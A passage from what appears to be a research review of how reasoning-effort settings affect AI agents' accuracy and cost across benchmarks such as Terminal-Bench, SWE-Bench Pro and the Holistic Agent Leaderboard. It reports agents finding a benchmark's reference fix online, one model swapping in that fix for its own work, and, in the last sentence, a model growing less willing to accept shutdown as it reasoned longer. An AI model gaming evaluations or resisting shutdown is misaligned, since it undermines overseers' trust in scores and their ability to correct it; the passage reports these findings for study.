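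The same comparison for every model suggests that much of the original benefit of higher effort came from material that the correction removed. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score changed from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest.

| Model | Original environment | Corrected environment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | +45.5 | +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | +15.9 | +11.4 |
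| GPT-5.6-sol | +15.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.0 | −6.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | +4.5 | −11.4 |
| Inkling | +47.7 | +29.5 |
| Kimi K3 | +27.3 | +15.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +25.0 | +18.2 |

In the original environment, the eight models together solved 185 of 352 tasks at their lowest effort settings and 276 at their highest. In the corrected environment, they solved 177 and 206. The correction removed eight successes at the lowest settings and 70 at the highest, and the average gain from raising effort fell from 26 percentage points to 8.

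The figures for any single model are imprecise because each of the 44 tasks is worth 2.3 points. The correction may also have blocked some legitimate research, such as reading documentation online, which agents would presumably do more of at high effort. Finding the reference fix did not always change the result. On one task, GPT-5.6-sol wrote a working solution at xhigh, then found the reference fix and replaced its own file with it. The same model solved that task with no reasoning and without the fix, at about a fifth of the cost.

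### The cost of effort on tasks that need little

Sun and colleagues measured wasted effort by comparing costs on tasks that a model solved at every setting. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on these tasks, though most increases were much smaller. Between low and xhigh, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost per task rose 2.5-fold on Terminal-Bench and 4.5-fold on the original SWE-Bench Pro (from $0.27 to $1.24).

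Agents become expensive partly because the model reprocesses the whole history of the task on every call. If each call adds a similar amount of text, the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol made 14.7 calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh, a 1.93-fold increase that would multiply the input by about 3.7. The actual input charge rose 3.5-fold, from $0.17 to $0.60.

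The same mechanism can make the lowest setting more expensive than a higher one. GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 calls with reasoning off on tasks that it solved with 5.4 calls at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off.

These comparisons cover only tasks that are easy for the model, so they show the waste from using high effort on easy work, not whether high effort is worth its price on a mix of tasks. The waste also depends on the harness. Weinberger and Hozez tested Claude Sonnet 5 in a harness that requested heavy reasoning at every step by default. Software that adjusted the effort to the task cut the cost by 75%, and all 15 runs still succeeded. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same software saved only about 19%.

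### Retrying at top effort after a failed check

When it is unclear in advance which tasks need high effort, one option is to try the lowest setting first and use the highest only if the result fails a check. Sun and colleagues call this naïve laddering. For every model and benchmark, it did at least as well as always using the highest setting. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3% at 30.5% lower cost. However, laddering cost more than the highest setting alone for four of the eight models, including 88% more for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

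The researchers calculated this result from existing runs, counting a task as solved if the model solved it at either the lowest or the highest setting. That total cannot be smaller than the total for the highest setting alone, so part of the result was certain in advance.

Laddering also gets two attempts, while the fixed setting gets one. Sun and colleagues used the DeepSWE runs to make a fairer comparison that allows a second attempt in every case. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task when the model retries only after a failure.

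| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |

Two attempts at xhigh solved the most tasks for every model, so the low-effort attempt's only advantage is its lower cost. Starting at low effort reduced cost by 37% and lowered accuracy by 3 points for GPT-5.6-sol, but it lowered accuracy by more than 13 points for GPT-5.6-luna.

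Whether laddering saves money depends on the first attempt's cost and success rate. If a low-effort run costs a fraction r of a top-effort run and solves a share p of the tasks, laddering costs on average r + (1 − p) times as much as always using top effort, so it is cheaper when p is greater than r. For example, a first attempt that costs a third as much and solves 60% of tasks would save 27%. Real savings tend to be smaller because tasks that fail at low effort usually also cost more at high effort.

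Sun and colleagues checked attempts with the benchmarks' own graders, so all these figures are for a check that is always right. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol failed about 20 tasks at low effort and solved about 10 of them on the retry. If the check had wrongly accepted half of the failed attempts, the retry would have solved only about five, and laddering would have done no better than xhigh alone.

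Weinberger and Hozez simulated a rule that decided whether to raise effort using only the evidence visible during a run. It called for more effort on about two-thirds of tasks and did not improve the balance of cost and success for either model tested. When Sun and colleagues asked models to choose a setting themselves after reading the task, the choices were not consistently better than random ones.

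### Limits on time and on actions

Weinberger and Hozez work for the company PointFive, and their paper proposes software for controlling what agents spend, so they have an interest in finding waste. However, they registered their main comparisons in advance. They used the size of the required fix to choose 25 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and ran two models on them in Claude Code.

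| Model | Solved at low | Solved at high | Solved at xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 of 25 | 18 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 of 25 | 19 of 25 | 17 of 25 |

In the main comparison, between low and xhigh effort, Sonnet 5 gained six tasks that it had failed at low and lost one that it had solved (p = 0.125). In a secondary comparison, between low and high, it gained seven and lost none (p = 0.016). Opus 5 gained one task and lost two between low and xhigh, and none of these changes recurred on a second run. Its cost per solved task rose from $0.75 to $3.62.

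All six runs that hit the time limit were at high or xhigh, as were all four that ended with no code changes. Two-thirds of the runs were at those settings, so six timeouts placed at random would all fall there about 8% of the time. The count alone is therefore weak evidence, but longer runs are naturally more likely to reach a time limit. Opus 5 lost two tasks at xhigh. One timed out with nothing written. More time might have helped in that run, but not in the other, where the agent made a wider change than the task needed and broke tests that had previously passed.

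A spending limit can have the same effect. Sun and colleagues followed SWE-Bench Pro's rule that a run costing more than $5 counts as a failure even if its solution works, which penalises expensive settings.

A limit on the number of actions can instead favour high effort, because thinking for longer uses no actions. Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) found this in *ScrambleToolBench*, where an agent has 28 commands with meaningless names and must learn what each one does by trying it. An episode has five tasks of up to 100 actions each. In a harder version called drift, seven of the names change meaning between tasks.

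Under drift, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 12 of 20 episodes at low effort and all 20 at high effort (paired test, p = 0.008). It ran out of actions in all eight low-effort failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 2 completed episodes at low effort to 18 at high effort, and its low-effort failures came from giving up early. Under drift, Sonnet 5 also used the most tokens per solved task at low effort (13,274, compared with 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high) because it spent so many on failed attempts.

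Sonnet 5 took fewer extra actions at medium and high effort than at low effort, but it did not search by a better method. The seven command names exchange functions in a cycle, so an agent can follow the cycle to the function it needs. If the command that used to list files now shows the time, the agent can next try the command that used to show the time, and continue this way until one lists files. This takes at most six extra calls, and an agent using the method would need 4.25 extra actions per task on average. Sonnet 5 needed 38 at low effort, 31 at medium and 32 at high. At both low and high effort, it tried the next name in the cycle on about 14% of opportunities, slightly above the 10.6% expected from random choice.

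### Gains on other agent benchmarks

Other comparisons of effort settings have had mixed results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, discussed in the next section, found lower accuracy at higher effort in most of its runs. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found mostly improvement. Its agents read the source code of a real program and try to write an input that makes the program take a particular branch, which is useful for finding security flaws. The researchers tested GLM-5.1 on 60 such tasks, once at each setting. With a tool that reported how close each attempt came, the model solved 15 tasks at low effort, 17 at medium and 23 at high. Without the tool, it solved 4, 2 and 11.

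When the agent had the tool, high effort helped mainly in the last stage of the task. The agent reached the right function about as often at high effort as at low, but once there, it more often satisfied the condition guarding the branch. These are single runs on 60 tasks, so chance could affect the results a lot. In the same paper's main results, GLM-5.1 at its default effort solved 14 tasks with the tool and one without it, fewer than at any of the three named settings. If the default is the same as one of those settings, the difference between the two runs is entirely noise.

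*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, the newest model in these comparisons, on building 101 financial spreadsheets in Claude Code. Its average score rose from 86.9 out of 100 at low effort to 88.3 at high and 90.1 at max. The gain is larger than it looks on this scale, because returning the original file unchanged would score about 50. Max effort recovered about a quarter of the 13.1 points that the model missed at low effort.

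The score combines up to 126 criteria per spreadsheet, many of them about layout and format, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more correct results. Poeltl and colleagues also define a stricter pass rate, which requires every calculated answer to be right. The best agent in their study passed only 16% of the tasks. They do not compare pass rates across effort settings. They also give no uncertainty interval for the differences between settings, so the trend is only suggestive.

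Effort may matter less when an agent can already build a reasonable solution quickly. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, to model how people behaved in a cooperative word game. In each run, an agent tried to optimise one of four measures of accuracy at one of three effort settings. Across 140 valid runs, higher effort increased the typical number of new tokens 2.4-fold for Codex and threefold for Claude Code, and both wrote longer programs. Accuracy improved slightly on average for all four measures, but no improvement was significant after correction for multiple tests.

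He and colleagues also combined accuracy, money and time into one utility score. The score fell as effort rose in all eight combinations of agent and measure, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. Because the score gives equal weight to accuracy and to savings in money and time, it falls whenever spending or time rises clearly and accuracy barely changes. The drop therefore doesn't show that the agents' models got worse. A user who cared more about accuracy could draw the opposite conclusion from the same runs.

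## Why it matters whether a result is reported as no gain or as a loss

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tables show that higher effort did not raise accuracy in most runs, but that it lowered accuracy in slightly fewer than half. The usual summary, which the previous section repeated, wrongly says that higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

### What the leaderboard's tables show

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They compared a lower effort setting with a higher one for 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. For o4-mini, the settings were low and high. For three Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1), they were no reasoning and "high", which their software set to a budget of only 4,096 tokens. The Claude comparisons therefore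 test whether some thinking helps, but provide little evidence about very long thinking.

The paper describes the result in three ways. The caption to the chart of the 36 comparisons says that higher effort "does not improve accuracy" in 21 of them, the main text calls those 21 "equal or lower", and the abstract reports higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs". Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) kept the abstract's wording in the ICLR conference version, and Sun and colleagues repeat it when they cite the result. The scores in the paper's appendix give these counts:

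| Accuracy at the higher setting | Claude models | o4-mini | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Higher | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Average change (points) | −1.4 | +4.1 | +0.4 |

Of the 36 comparisons, 17 (47%) were falls, 15 were rises and four were ties. Adding the ties to the falls gives 21, a majority. A split of 17 falls to 15 rises would be ordinary if effort made no difference.

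Sampling error could easily explain all but one of the 17 falls. On TAU-bench Airline, which simulates an airline's customer service desk, Claude Opus 4.1 completed 27 of 50 tasks without reasoning and 16 with it. The p-value for that fall is about 0.03 if the two scores are treated as independent, and chance alone would produce about one fall with a p-value that low in 36 comparisons. Two of the rises are also too large for sampling error to easily explain. One of them, o4-mini's rise from 30.9% to 58.0% on 307 programming problems from the USACO competition, is far too large to be chance. A paired test on the individual tasks might detect more changes in either direction.

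Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they ran most evaluations only once because of cost. Later figures show how unstable the scores can be. With the same agent software, o4-mini scores 53.1% on USACO at low effort and 64.8% at high effort on the website of the project, Princeton University's *HAL*. The low-effort score is 22 points higher than in the paper, and the apparent benefit of high effort has shrunk from 27 points to 12. The listed costs have also changed, so the website is presumably reporting new runs.

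Higher effort had no consistent effect in this sample. Most runs showed no improvement, but reporting that most runs lost accuracy would be false and would lead some readers to different decisions.

### What a buyer loses

A buyer deciding whether to pay for a higher reasoning setting can treat a plateau and a decline alike, because neither justifies the price. The difference matters to a buyer who already has the higher setting, perhaps because it is the default or comes with a flat subscription. On a plateau, the extra computation does no harm beyond any added expense and delay, but in a decline it also makes the results worse, so the buyer is better off without it even if it is free.

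Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks at a higher reasoning setting, which adds 10 cents to the cost of each. A right answer is worth $5, and a wrong one costs $20 to fix. If accuracy stays the same, the company wastes $100. If accuracy falls by 3 points, the company also loses 30 right answers worth $150 and pays $600 to fix 30 more mistakes, for a total of $850.

One of Kapoor and colleagues' comparisons shows no gain and another shows a loss, though neither is statistically conclusive. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, o4-mini scored 27.4% at both reasoning settings, while the cost rose from $3.95 to $11.18. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of published research from its code, Opus 4.1 with the benchmark's own agent software fell from 23 successes in 45 to 19, while the cost rose from $412 to $510.

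The provider's bill doesn't include the user's time. Sun and colleagues valued waiting at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour and added it to the cost of running GPT-5.6-terra on Terminal-Bench, where the model solved 74.2% of tasks at both high and xhigh effort. Waiting made up more than 80% of the estimated total cost at each setting. For a user who waits for the agent, the main loss from choosing xhigh over high is therefore time, though someone who does other work while it runs would lose less.

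A decline on one kind of task can also offset a gain on another when a company uses a single effort setting for everything. If high effort adds 10 points on the hardest 30% of tasks and doesn't change accuracy on the easier 70%, overall accuracy rises by 3 points. If high effort also lowers accuracy on the easier tasks by 3 points, overall accuracy rises by only 0.9 points. If a report described the easier tasks as showing "no improvement" in both cases, readers would not see the reason to use separate settings.

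Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, the economists' term for a service whose buyers cannot tell how much of it they needed even after receiving it. Whether an agent succeeds or fails at high effort, the buyer doesn't learn whether low effort would have succeeded. To find out, the buyer has to run a sample of tasks at both settings, several times each.

### When extra work can be thrown away

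Performance should never fall as a system uses more test-time compute, because the system could return the answer it had before. Economists call a similar assumption free disposal. If a producer can throw away surplus goods at no cost, having more of them never makes the producer worse off.

Kapoor and colleagues make a similar assumption when they plot the best accuracy available at each cost. Their frontier starts at zero cost and zero accuracy, because a customer can always choose to use no agent. It also includes random mixtures of agents, such as using one for 30% of tasks and another for 70%. This frontier cannot fall as cost rises, even if individual models get worse at higher effort. It leaves out settings that cost more and achieve less, and the most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks.

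The simplest way to avoid losses from extra compute is to choose one setting for a whole set of tasks. An engineer who knows that average accuracy peaks at 4,000 tokens can set the limit there and avoid the decline without knowing which individual answers are right. However, the model will then miss every problem it would have solved only with more tokens.

Keeping the best answer to each problem could achieve more, but it requires a way to recognise that answer. Suppose both budgets solve B problems, only the larger budget solves G, and only the smaller solves L. If the software picks the right result in a share s of the G + L problems where only one budget succeeded, it solves

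B + s(G + L)

Always stopping at the smaller budget solves B + L, so running both budgets and choosing between their answers is better only if s exceeds L/(G + L).

In the Terminal-Bench runs discussed in the previous section, GPT-5.6-sol solved 68 tasks at both high and xhigh effort, 8 only at high and 5 only at xhigh.

| How the software chooses | Tasks solved out of 89 |
|---|---|
| Always xhigh | 73 |
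| Coin toss between the two results | 74.5 |
| Always high | 76 |
| Picks the right result in 80% of the 13 disputed tasks | 78.4 |
| Always picks the right result | 81 |

The software must be right in at least 62% of the disputed tasks to match high effort alone, and it requires two runs. Two runs at high effort might do equally well, since the 13 differences could be due to chance. Recognising the right answer also mattered in the maze experiment described earlier, where a looped model's decline disappeared once a program checked the routes. Retrying after failure also depends on recognising the right answer.

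A perfect selector can turn a decline in performance into a plateau, but it can't recover the money and time already spent. Some actions also can't be undone. Kapoor and colleagues found that an Opus 4.1 agent in the simulated airline paid with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the charge. In a real booking system, keeping the agent's earlier plan would not have helped after that point. An engineer can make an agent's software changes reversible by saving the files before each one, but with payments and messages, the agent has to stop before acting.

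### Why an evaluator has to test several budgets

An evaluator who wants to measure a model's best performance might test it only at the largest budget. That score will be too low if accuracy has already declined from its peak, or if it is still rising and a bigger budget would raise it further. It is a fair estimate only if accuracy has leveled off, and the evaluator cannot tell whether it has by testing a single budget.

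Sun and colleagues tested eight models on Terminal-Bench at different effort settings. Among the settings that used reasoning, the highest gave the sole best score for four models, tied for the best score for two, and scored lower than another setting for two. Kimi K3 scored 73.0% at its highest setting, which placed it fourth. It scored 80.9% at high effort, a lower setting, which would place it second even if every other model were also judged at its best setting. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80%, testing Kimi K3 only at maximum effort would not have triggered them. These are single runs, so the evaluator would need to repeat the best setting before relying on its score.

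METR (2026), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, argues that a score at one fixed level of spending is unsatisfactory if returns have not levelled off even at high spending. It notes that new models tend to make the largest difference at high spending, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. Two models could therefore look similar on a small budget and very different on a large one.

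METR suggests also reporting the marginal return. When each doubling of spending adds a constant amount to the score, that amount is a natural measure. When the score follows a power law, the natural measure is the elasticity, which is the change in the logarithm of the score divided by the change in the logarithm of spending. With an elasticity of 0.3, doubling the spending multiplies the score by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. An elasticity of zero means the score has plateaued, and a negative elasticity means it is falling. If the score rises and then falls, a single elasticity for the whole curve would average the two parts and could be near zero, so the evaluator still needs to publish the score at each budget.

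Testing a model at many reasoning budgets is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent an average of more than $450 per evaluation on the web browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web. At that price, testing one model ten times at each of four settings would cost more than $18,000. They left Opus 4.1 out of this benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. An evaluator with limited funds can first run fewer tasks at more settings to find where the performance curve bends, then spend the rest on settings near that point.

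### Limits that come from training

A forecaster wants to know whether a limit found in one model will also hold for the next. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the amount of computation they used on a single task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. He calls the ability to keep improving compute extrapolation. A model trained with chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens has some of this ability if it keeps improving when given a million, and lacks it if it gains nothing from them.

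Tillman defines the training limit, N, so that tasks using at most N arithmetic operations account for 99% of all training compute. This keeps rare, very large tasks from setting the limit. If a model used 10^17 operations on every training task except one, and 10^21 on that one, it would learn little from the larger task.

Two quantities then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares performance beyond N with a forecast from smaller budgets. If f is the curve fitted to performance below N, the slope at compute c is the number p for which

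performance at c = f(N) + p × [f(c) − f(N)]

A slope of 1 means the old trend continues unchanged, and a slope of zero means the model has gained nothing since N. In this invented example, the fitted curve rises by 5 points with each doubling.

| Compute per task | Accuracy predicted by the fitted curve | Measured accuracy | Slope p |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 60 | 60 | – |
| 2N | 65 | 63 | 0.6 |
| 4N | 70 | 65 | 0.5 |
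| 8N | 75 | 66 | 0.4 |
| 16N | 80 | 66 | 0.3 |
| 32N | 85 | 65 | 0.2 |

The ceiling is 8, because accuracy stops rising at 8N. The slope is still positive at 32N even though accuracy has begun to fall, since p measures the total gain since N. The slope would become negative only if accuracy dropped below 60%. A forecaster who uses Tillman's two measures to look for declines therefore also needs the marginal return between neighbouring budgets.

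Tillman thinks there is good evidence that training budgets limited early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. He believes developers began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains, and that better management of long contexts and teams of agents will raise both the ceiling and the slope. In many cases he expects either no absolute ceiling or a ceiling thousands to a million times above N. If he is right, a plateau or decline in a model from early 2025 is evidence about how developers trained that model and a poor guide to later ones. The looped models discussed earlier support part of this view, since InfiLoop removed a decline with a new rule for updating its state, without any larger change to the task.

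Tillman's account is hard for outsiders to test because developers rarely publish how much compute they used on each training task. When a model improves up to a million tokens, an outsider can't tell whether it was trained at that length or is extrapolating from training at a tenth of it. He also expects compute extrapolation to make evaluations of dangerous capabilities much harder. A user with far more money than the evaluator could reach performance that neither the evaluation nor the training run produced.

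Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* illustrates a related pattern with made-up data. For short tasks, doubling the task length roughly doubles the cost, as it does for a human worker. Beyond some length, each further gain takes a model increasingly more compute, and its performance levels off. More capable models keep cost roughly proportional to task length for longer tasks. The limit again depends on the model, but it shifts with general capability rather than with the length of training tasks.

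A decline can be a better sign for future performance than a plateau at the same final score. A model that falls from 66% to 57% has shown it can solve at least 66% of the problems, so a better stopping rule or a change in training might quickly recover the difference. A model that has never exceeded 57% may be unable to solve more. A forecaster can tell these cases apart by checking coverage or which problems the model gained and lost.

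### Reasons for calm

Most of the accuracy drops on the leaderboard were small, with a median of 3.6 points. The four largest came from TAU-bench and CORE-Bench, which have 50 and 45 tasks, so a single task changes the score by at least 2 points. On the two benchmarks with about 300 tasks each, accuracy fell in two comparisons, stayed the same in one and rose in six.

Whether reasoning raised or lowered a score also depended on the software around the model. On CORE-Bench, reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 3.7's score by 11 points in the benchmark's own agent and raised it by 7 points in a general-purpose one. Other factors can affect scores far more than effort does. When the Princeton researchers later ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in Claude Code, it scored 77.8%, and checking the grades by hand raised this to 95.5%. Grading errors had lowered the score by about 18 points, a larger drop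 than 16 of the 17 attributed to higher effort.

Once found, many declines are also easy to avoid by lowering a limit, adding a checker or changing how the model is trained. A warning that "more thinking makes models worse" would lead users to give up gains such as o4-mini's on USACO.

### Reasons a flat average is not enough

Opus 4.1 solved 27 of 50 software tasks at both settings, one of the leaderboard's four ties. It could have solved the same 27 tasks both times, or lost as many as 23 of them and gained an equal number of others.

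Some of that turnover is harmless chance, as Sun and colleagues found when they compared repeated runs. The turnover matters when the lost tasks have something in common. Suppose a company processes 900 invoices and 100 contracts, and higher reasoning effort spoils nine invoices while fixing nine contracts. The overall score is unchanged, but a customer who sends only invoices now gets worse service. Repeated runs would reveal this loss if the results were reported separately for each type of task. If the results were averaged across all tasks, more runs would only make the flat average look more certain.

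Mistakes can also get worse while the score stays flat. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. If higher effort turned some refusals into leaks, accuracy would not change. No accuracy score would have shown that Claude Sonnet 4 became less willing to accept being turned off as it reasoned for longer, either.
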